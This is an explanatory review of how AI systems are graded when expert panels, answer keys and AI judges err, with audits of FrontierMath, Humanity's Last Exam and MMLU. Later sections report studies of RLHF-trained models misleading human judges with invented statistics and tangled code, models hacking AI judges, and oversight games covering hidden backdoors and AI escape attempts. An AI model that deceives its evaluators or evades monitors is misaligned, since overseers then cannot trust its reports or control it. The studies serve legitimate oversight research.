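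There is little evidence that agreement falls as questions get harder. In *MA-Bench*, an AI judge matched the expert majority about equally well at all three levels of difficulty, with kappas of 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51. Agreement seems to depend more on whether a question calls for judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who read papers on whether microbes cause cancer disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items but on 19.8% of overall ratings, such as how reliable a paper was. Part of that gap may come from the format, because rating scales can leave more room for small differences. In First Proof's second batch, by contrast, referees working at the frontier of mathematics mostly agreed, though they debated whether to reject one proof that relied on an unproved claim or ask for major revisions.

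When experts disagree, it is hard to check any other grader against them. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set minimum levels of expert agreement in advance, at 0.80 and 0.667, but its experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. Two AI judges agreed with individual experts more (0.59 and 0.55) than the experts agreed with one another (0.48). A judge can match each member of an inconsistent panel more often than the members match each other, so this result does not show that the judges are better than the experts.

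Evaluators often deal with this by dropping the contested cases. *MA-Bench* left out its 26 ties when it calculated how often the judge was right. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automated proof graders from only those First Proof answers on which the referees agreed. This is sensible because a contested answer has no settled mark to compare with. But the resulting scores describe the clearer cases, and an automated grader may do worse on the rest.

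### Copying expert judgement

If experts are scarce, an evaluator can try to record their judgement once and reuse it. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) do this in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interview senior experts about specific AI answers, asking what the experts noticed and what would have changed their minds. They turn the recurring reasoning into written standards, which a mostly separate group of experts uses to label a set of answers. Unclear standards are revised. Once the standards are final, engineers adjust an AI judge to match the experts' labels as closely as possible, then test it on answers it has not seen.

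They tried the method on AI answers about political news. Two experts labelled each item, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The table gives the experts' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement. It gives the judge's performance as F1, which is 1 when the judge finds every label and adds no false ones.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against final labels (F1) |
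|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Agreement on political lean fell just short of the 0.67 target, and the other measures met it. The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own ways of rating sources without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 at spotting bad sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. Part of this gap arose because the experts had decided which categories of source counted as bad, while the agents had to guess. Even the expert-guided judge's scores for the overall sourcing of an answer correlated only modestly (0.37) with the experts' scores.

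The published results cover only political and news content, and each new field needs its own experts, standards and topics. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that a different panel might have produced different labels. Within a field, the method can save many hours, since a finished judge can mark any number of answers like those the experts labelled. It helps less with the hardest questions. If an AI system recommends a treatment for reasons that none of the interviewed doctors had considered, the judge may be unable to assess it using their standards, and somebody still has to find a doctor who can.

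### Experts working with AI help

Another reply is that AI can help less specialised people mark harder work. An experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) suggests that such people may also defer to the AI more readily. Experts judged which parts of long AI-written answers were relevant. For the questions on which they and an AI judge disagreed most, they were then shown the disagreements, with the AI's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. Experts working near their specialism were more willing to adopt the AI's answer than those working within it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004).

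A kidney specialist marking a question about the heart may be right to switch to the AI's answer, because she has more to learn from its explanation than she would in her own field. But she is also less likely to notice if the explanation is wrong. AI help lets her mark more questions, but her marks on those outside her field increasingly depend on the AI's judgment. The help is safer when it produces something she can check. For example, an AI search found a reference that made one of First Proof's candidate problems easy, and the mathematician who wrote the problem could confirm this by reading the reference.

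## Answer keys that are wrong or cannot be written

The experts who write hard questions also write the answers, and they get some of them wrong. Nobody is likely to notice these errors while the systems are weak, because a weak system would probably fail those questions anyway, but a strong system loses marks when it answers them correctly.

Wrong keys are hard to separate from other faults. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) lists them alongside ambiguous questions and grading errors, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Any of these faults can cause a good answer to be marked wrong, and audits often count them together.

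### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, as Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe in *FrontierMath*. Each problem had to be unpublished and have an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number or a matrix. The answers also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing them. OpenAI paid for the work and has access to most of the problems and solutions.

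Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed again, and about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images.

The true rate was much higher. In January 2026, Epoch fixed three problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes. A fault in the grading program affected one of them, and the other two had errors in their wording. Several models had been giving the right answer to one of these as it was misstated. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them before changing the scores. In June it reported errors in 42% of the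 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| Part of the test | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, were not more likely to have errors than easier problems, but Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and 5 of the 128 faulty problems in the easier tiers.

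The reviewers in 2024 probably missed so many errors because solving one of these problems can take a specialist several days. A reviewer is therefore tempted to read through the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and may overlook whatever the author overlooked. An AI system that can solve the problem provides an independent solution to compare with the author's. The errors became easy to find at about the time that models became good enough for the errors to lower their scores.

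Scores rose for every model while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The most striking reported change was in GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave as 35.4% in April. Its score on the corrected test was 72.5% ± 7.1 points, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that takes the figure from the LM Council leaderboard.

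Corrections can hardly explain all of that rise. The earlier score corresponds to 17 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch keeps private. Even if GPT-5.5 had first failed all twelve problems that Epoch later corrected, then solved all twelve and kept its original 17, it would have only 29 out of 41, or 71%. Different test settings may account for some of the rise, and so may luck, because a model does not solve the same problems on every attempt. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

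### What a bad key does to a score

Suppose that a share e of a test's questions have wrong keys. Let p be the share of the sound questions that a system answers correctly, and let q be the chance that its answer to a broken question matches the wrong key. The sound questions contribute (1 − e)p to its score and the broken ones contribute eq, so:

observed score = (1 − e)p + eq

If 20% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect system scores 80%, because it never matches a wrong answer. A system that gets 60% of the correctly keyed questions right scores 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, if it also never matches a wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer as the key on half of the wrongly keyed questions, it gains 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points, and scores 58%.

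Subtracting the observed score from p gives e(p − q), the amount the bad key takes off the system's score. This loss grows with p, so better systems lose more. When FrontierMath appeared, no model solved more than 2% of it. Even if 42% of the problems were already faulty, correcting them would have added less than 1.5 points to a score of 2%, too little to notice.

By 2026 the errors were lowering the best models' scores by about 35 points, and the formula predicts this drop well. In Tiers 1–3, e is 128/300, or 0.427, and q should be close to zero because the answers are hard to guess. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 87.7% on the corrected problems, according to leaderboard figures reported by Digital Applied. The formula therefore predicts a score of 0.573 × 0.877, or 50.3%, on the old version, where OpenAI had reported 52.4%.

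A wrong answer key also limits how high anyone can score, and this limit is easy to mistake for a limit of AI. In October 2025, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which together had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later found no errors in 58% of the problems. The models may therefore have been close to solving every problem with a correct key, although they could also have passed some problems that had minor faults.

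If every system matches the key's wrong answers at the same rate, those errors shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order, which is probably why the FrontierMath rankings barely moved. The order can change if some systems share more of the key's mistakes than others. If 20% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that gets 90% of the other questions right and matches half of the wrong answers scores 82%, while a system that answers every question correctly scores 80%.

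A system might match a wrong key because it learned from the same mistaken sources as the person who wrote the key, or because it saw the key in training. On a guessproof test, a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong answer by luck, so evaluators could use such matches to look for leaks. A simpler check is to compare scores on questions the developer has seen with scores on questions it hasn't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

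### Humanity's Last Exam

Answer keys should be easiest to get right in mathematics, because people can usually settle who is correct. Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 very hard questions from the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check them all in *HLE-Verified*.

Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Leading AI models also tried each question eight times, and reviewers at Alibaba, where the researchers work, weighed both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and the reviewers chose a final version that changed as little as possible. They revised 1,143 questions and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions don't affect scores because they changed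 only the explanation, which isn't graded.

One faulty question was about a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say how often the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The key's answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences between computer operations. The correct answer is always, so a careful system would have been marked wrong for giving the textbook answer.

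The table shows scores on the text-only questions of the original and revised exams, and on only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
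| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

As with FrontierMath, the order of the models stayed the same after the revision, but the gaps between them changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8, whereas the formula predicts that correcting a key should widen gaps when q is equal across models. The narrower lead would fit if the stronger models had matched more of the old keys, and they did score higher on the changed questions before the revision.

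The faulty keys also made the models look overconfident. Zhai and colleagues compared how sure each model was with how often it was right. On the changed questions, the error in GPT-5.2's confidence fell from 63 to 28 on their scale, where 0 is perfect. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the faulty keys had marked wrong.

After the revision, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole, so these were relatively easy questions that had looked hard. This could be because the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions that the leading models of the time could not answer, and an easy question with a wrong key would have seemed to be one of them.

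Tests that use pictures provide direct evidence of this effect. In one such test, VQA, ten people answered each question, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counted the official answer as disputed if no more than three of them had given it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all questions, but for 53% of those that every model failed. One disputed answer was "dissecting worm", which two of the ten had given. An evaluator who keeps only the questions that models fail will therefore collect bad keys.

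But the models also helped find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam and suggested corrections. If the reviewers leaned towards the models' answers, that bias would also make the revised questions look easier, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Using AI to check its own test

An AI system that helps correct a test's answer key can raise its own score, because it gains a mark each time the evaluators change the key to match its answer. It deserves the mark if the old key was wrong, but if the evaluators changed the key only because they trusted the system, they are grading it against its own answer.

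A study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, found that strong models can be very reliable at identifying errors in an answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 of its questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and found that the key was wrong in all 63 and the models were right in 61. One question asked how importing an entertainment system from China affects American net exports and GDP. The key's answer was that both fall. The models chose the correct answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because GDP counts only domestic production.

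Even if the key turned out to be right in all six unsettled cases, the models would have been right to reject it in 63 of 69, or 91%. But of the 85 keys that an earlier expert review had corrected among the same questions, the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34, so the method missed 60% of the known errors. If it finds 40% of errors elsewhere too, the 63 bad keys it found would be part of a total of about 158, or 3% of the questions.

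The missed errors can inflate the system's score. Suppose a test of 100 questions has 20 wrong keys, and a system answers 48 of the 80 sound questions correctly. On the 20 broken questions, it gives the same wrong answer as the key 10 times and the correct answer 10 times. It scores 58, and a complete audit would not change that, because the system would lose ten marks and gain ten. An audit of only the questions on which the system disagreed with the key would add the ten marks without removing the other ten, for a score of 68.

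*From Small to Large* (2026) shows how hard it is to rule this out. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of a medical test without seeing other models' answers, and a second reviewer, told to defend the keys, re-examined every objection. Of 136 objections, 125 survived. They covered 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, but none of 60 questions on which all twelve had matched the key. Most keys that every model matches are probably sound, but an AI auditor that shares the other models' misconceptions would miss any that are wrong.

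Only 22 of the 125 keys flagged in the audit were plainly wrong. Three were out of date, 37 had an equally defensible alternative, and 63 belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight AI answers to each of a large set of medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong on 13% to 22% of the questions in three standard tests, and on 79% in the hardest test. These figures count any answer that differs from the published key as wrong, so some of the errors may be in the key, and unanimity cannot show which. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats agreement against a key as a reason to review the key, not as proof that it is wrong. Its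 manual check of three disputed questions from the science benchmark GPQA found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one.

Answers therefore have to be checked against something that does not share the models' mistakes. In mathematics, a person can often recompute an answer with ordinary software or substitute it back into the problem. In medicine, a doctor can look for published evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* found that when models were shown retrieved evidence against their shared answer, they abandoned 14% to 27% of their wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of their right ones. Telling the models to argue the opposite side, without new evidence, changed none of 746 shared answers.

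Human experts can provide an independent check if they work out their own answers before they see the AI's. Reviewers who only work through a list of AI objections may approve too many, especially outside their specialism. Experts should also check some questions at random, including ones that no model disputes. In the earlier review of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues looked for errors directly, so they could find ones the models missed. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. But a random check of FrontierMath in 2024 had found only 5% of problems faulty, so independence is not enough if the checkers cannot do the mathematics well.

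### Questions without a key

The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam are a different problem, because nobody involved could tell whether the key was right. Checking some of them would have taken an authoritative reference or a specialist that the researchers did not have. Others depended on unstated assumptions, or the experts disagreed about them. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers could neither confirm nor reject about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to questions that did not pass the first check. In mathematics and biology they could usually decide, and most of the answers they did not validate were wrong.

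More experts might settle some of these questions, but no expert can write a key for a question that nobody has answered. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether an AI system can recommend a treatment for a disease that has no established one. She can't mark its recommendation against a key until somebody has run a trial.

Sometimes an evaluator can check an answer without knowing it beforehand. Epoch AI does this for open mathematical problems, using programs that test whether a proposed solution has the required properties. In *About FrontierMath*, it guesses that between 10% and 40% of these problems have no solution that could pass, so a system may fail one because no such solution exists.

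Without such a check, the doctor can still learn a little by comparing systems. Suppose two systems recommend treatments for 100 patients, each patient has only one best treatment, and the systems disagree about 30 of them. Both may be right about the other 70, but at most one can be right about each of the 30. Together they can have at most 140 + 30 = 170 right answers out of 200, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. In general, if two systems disagree on a share d of the questions, their average accuracy is at most 1 − d/2.

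This gives an upper limit without an answer key, but no lower limit, since both systems could be wrong about every patient. Their agreement on the 70 is not strong evidence that they are right either, since different systems can make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. They would have done so 26% to 27% of the time if their errors had been unrelated.

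## How often judges are wrong as the gap grows

A grader who has no answer key can make two mistakes: rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of right answers that she marks as wrong, and the false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that she marks as right. If a system is right on a share p of the questions, then:

observed score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

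Suppose a doctor grades treatment recommendations from two systems, one right 70% of the time and the other 85%. She rejects 5% of the correct recommendations.

| Wrong answers she accepts | Score of the 70% system | Score of the 85% system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 80.75% | 14.25 points |
| 10% | 69.5% | 82.25% | 12.75 points |
| 50% | 81.5% | 88.25% | 6.75 points |

The measured difference is the true difference of 15 points multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.85 when she accepts 10% of wrong answers and 0.45 when she accepts 50%. At the higher rate, she needs about two and a half times as many questions to tell the systems apart with the same confidence. If r and a add up to 1, she accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so her scores can't distinguish the systems.

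Both scores also rise as the judge misses more errors. If a system's mistakes become subtler while its accuracy stays at 70%, its score can rise from 69.5% to 81.5%, which looks like progress.

### When the ranking reverses

The table assumes that both systems' mistakes are equally convincing. Suppose instead that the doctor accepts 10% of the stronger system's wrong answers but 70% of the weaker one's. The weaker system then scores 87.5%, and the stronger one 82.25%. If the stronger system's rate stays at 10%, the weaker system scores higher whenever she accepts more than 52.5% of its mistakes.

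AI judges can mistake wrong answers for right ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine models marked other models' answers to 8,707 questions without a key. The models being judged also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which was marked with a key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. If the judge rejected 5% of each model's right answers, it would have accepted about 54% of the smaller Qwen model's mistakes and 38% of the Llama model's. These are rough estimates, because the two formats may not be equally hard.

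Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with a correlation that averaged 0.84 across judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This fits Mahran's theory, in which a judge that confuses two things cannot detect the same confusion in an answer it marks. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. Judges could therefore accept wrong answers more often over time, even if they improve as fast as the systems they mark. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge while keeping the model's ability the same.

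A judge can also reverse a ranking by rejecting right answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two small models' reasoning on biology questions. Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of them and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%, but the judge passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. On a separate set of questions, it accepted more than 60% of both models' wrong answers and rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's.

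An evaluator who knows r and a can recover the true accuracy by solving the formula for p. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the error rates measured on Qwen's answers, Qwen's false lead grew from 12.7 points to 33. A different method, which used marked examples from each model, put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true figure. Any such correction needs a sample of correctly marked answers, so r and a are also unknown when a system has surpassed everyone who could mark the sample.

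### Training a system to win approval

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to produce answers that people approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes mistakes harder to catch. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write tests and run the code. The researchers knew which answers were right, so they could measure how often the judges were fooled.

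| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly got better at the tasks. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

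The capability gap did not widen in this experiment, because the models' accuracy stayed about the same. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and these misled people far less often when they were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that judges can accept wrong answers more often when developers optimise for approval, but it only suggests what would happen as systems become more capable. The judges might also have done better with more time.

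Later work replaced the human judges with AI. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, rewarding solutions accepted by a judge model that couldn't see the correct answer. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong solutions at first, and between 47% and 99% late in training. Accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and in several cases fell sharply. The strongest judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

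Wang also asked whether a judge's own skill or its lead over the trained model mattered more. The judge best at telling right solutions from wrong ones ended up accepting 47% to 54% of the wrong ones, while the weakest judges accepted nearly all. In one preplanned comparison, the judge with the larger lead but less skill was fooled 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the idea that the gap alone determines how easily a system can fool its judge. But only one of the twelve pairings had a judge smaller than the model it judged, and that judge accepted almost every wrong solution, so there was little room for a gap to make things worse. Wang concludes that twelve pairings are too few to tell whether skill or lead matters more.

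### Experiments that vary the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap more directly. They had models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to beat another model:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden enemy.
- In Debate, a judge hears two sides and picks the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
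- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

Engels and colleagues used each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as a measure of its general ability. In the Elo system, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten times out of eleven. The researchers fitted curves to the game results and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain of overseers in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and they fell further for stronger systems. Even the Debate rate is little better than guessing between the two sides, which would be right about half the time.

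Oversight failed for different reasons in different games. In Debate and Wargames, the overseen models did about equally well whatever their general ability, while the overseers did better as their own ability rose. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models, so the false acceptance rate, strictly speaking, did not rise with the ability of the model being checked. Engels and colleagues point out that the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

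*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a study by LASR Labs and others, also had earlier, weaker models compare the work of newer, stronger ones. It found that replacing the chosen judge with another of the three strongest earlier models typically changed the squared prediction error by 0.30, while having the judge score answers singly instead of in pairs changed it by 0.78. For judges of roughly similar ability, then, the scoring format mattered more than the choice of judge. These results do not show how a much weaker judge would do.

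### Graders of hard proofs

Experiments on mathematical proofs show how large graders' errors can be on difficult work. But these experiments mostly compare graders on a fixed set of proofs, so they don't measure how the errors grow as the gap widens.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems, and the proofs were marked by seven AI judges and by 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours on them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%. Even if that judge passed every proof the experts passed, it must also have passed about 70% of those they failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient but still marked proofs up by as much as 0.18 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

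Mistakes in advanced proofs can be hard to find because there are so few. According to *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, models typically add a single false claim or simplifying assumption to an otherwise sound argument. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a reader who compares their proofs may mistake agreement for confirmation.

AI graders can also be too strict. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same mark for solution quality 87% of the time, while the AI grader matched the graduates 67% of the time. When the human assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The AI often found the errors but rated them as more serious than the humans did.

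A strict passing rule can reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) required three AI judges to agree before a proof passed. On 1,000 gradings, this rule passed 45 proofs that a human grader failed and failed 76 that the human passed. The measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − a, so such a rule helps only if it lowers the false acceptance rate a by more than it raises the false rejection rate r. Some of the 121 disagreements may be the human's mistakes. Another model, GPT-5.5, re-marked a sample of them without knowing who had given which mark, and agreed with the judges 45% of the time. Of the 45 proofs that only the judges passed, 32 had received 4 or 5 points out of 7 from the human, marks that the judges' scale did not include.

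Similar totals can hide such errors. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, an AI judge scored GPT-5 at 82% and human experts scored it at 81%. But a judge that rejects 5% of right proofs and accepts 21% of wrong ones would also score a model at 81% if 81% of its proofs were right. To detect these errors, someone has to compare the judge's marks with the experts' marks proof by proof.

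Experts remain the best standard available, though an imperfect one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) planted errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' marks had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.76 with one another, higher than any AI grader's agreement with the experts.

### Changing the judge

Researchers often find that a system's score changes when only the judge changes. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about programs, replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge raised nine models' scores for the same answers by between 1.2 and 6.7 points. The unequal increases also changed the gaps between models. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) found that less capable judges generally gave higher marks for office work, as the formula would predict if they missed more errors. The best and worst systems mostly kept their ranks,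 but those in the middle changed places.

An overall score can also change little while many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of its instructions. One version asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28 percentage points higher with this version than when rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions, but the overall score fell by only 4 points.

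Sometimes the choice of judge hardly matters. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded about 437,000 answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of them, probably because many of the questions have short, definite answers.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge need not be more capable than the models it compares, as long as it makes the same errors on both, because those errors cancel. This works for the paper's purpose of detecting whether a model's behaviour has changed between versions. A judge with fixed error rates gives two equally good versions the same expected score, however inaccurate the judge is. But Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing during training, so the false acceptance rate differed before and after training, and a comparison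 of the two versions would have shown an improvement that had not happened.

### Being convincing and being right

Judges accept wrong answers more often when those answers are convincing, and a system can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with members of the public about British policy. The AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

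The main reason seems to be how much the systems wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, that number fell to about 12, and they did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

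The experiment shows that people can find a speaker persuasive while hardly noticing whether the claims are true. A grader with little time is in a similar position when she marks an answer in a field she does not know well. The experiment does not measure a false acceptance rate, though, because nobody asked the listeners to find errors and most policy questions have no answer key.

### Helping the judge

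People can judge better with AI help, even when the AI is unreliable. When Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching, people who could chat with an error-prone assistant did substantially better on hard questions than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. This is some of the most encouraging evidence against premise 4, though the participants were answering questions, not marking the work of a system trying to win their approval.

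Asking a weak judge several times improves its accuracy much less than letting it debate with a strong one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took a majority vote of five verdicts from the same small model, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% because it kept making the same mistakes. One weak judge's accuracy rose by 24 points, to 89.7%, when it debated with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so using it by itself would have worked as well. Evaluators don't have that option when the strongest available model is the one they are testing.

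Another approach is to have a critic point out flaws before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training a model against a critic made it less likely to exploit an AI judge. In a similar experiment the paper describes, answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In other experiments it cites, adding a critic without further training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic may be as able as the system, so this condition is easier to meet than finding an equally able human judge, but the judge still has to recognise which objections are sound.

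Experts who supervise an AI judge face the same difficulty. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. Experts objected to 51% of the false positives, 40% of the false negatives, and 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom acted on these doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

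## The cost of checking long programs and reports

Most of the graders discussed so far judged short answers. A long program or research report is harder to check because the grader has to find the errors, even if she would recognise each one on sight. She can reject a program after confirming one error, but she has to check every line to show that it is correct. As AI systems take on longer tasks, even skilled evaluators can therefore fall behind for lack of time.

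### The arithmetic of finding errors

Suppose a piece of work has a thousand steps and the system gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of at most one in about 19,500 steps. Error-free work is more common if errors cluster in a few pieces of work, and some errors are harmless. But at any given error rate per step, longer work is less likely to be entirely right.

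Suppose a reviewer reads a fifth of the work and spots 80% of the flaws in the part she reads. Her chance of catching any particular flaw is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so she misses it 84% of the time. If the work has five flaws, she misses all of them with probability 0.84^5, or about 42%. Her chance of finding all five is about 1 in 10,000.

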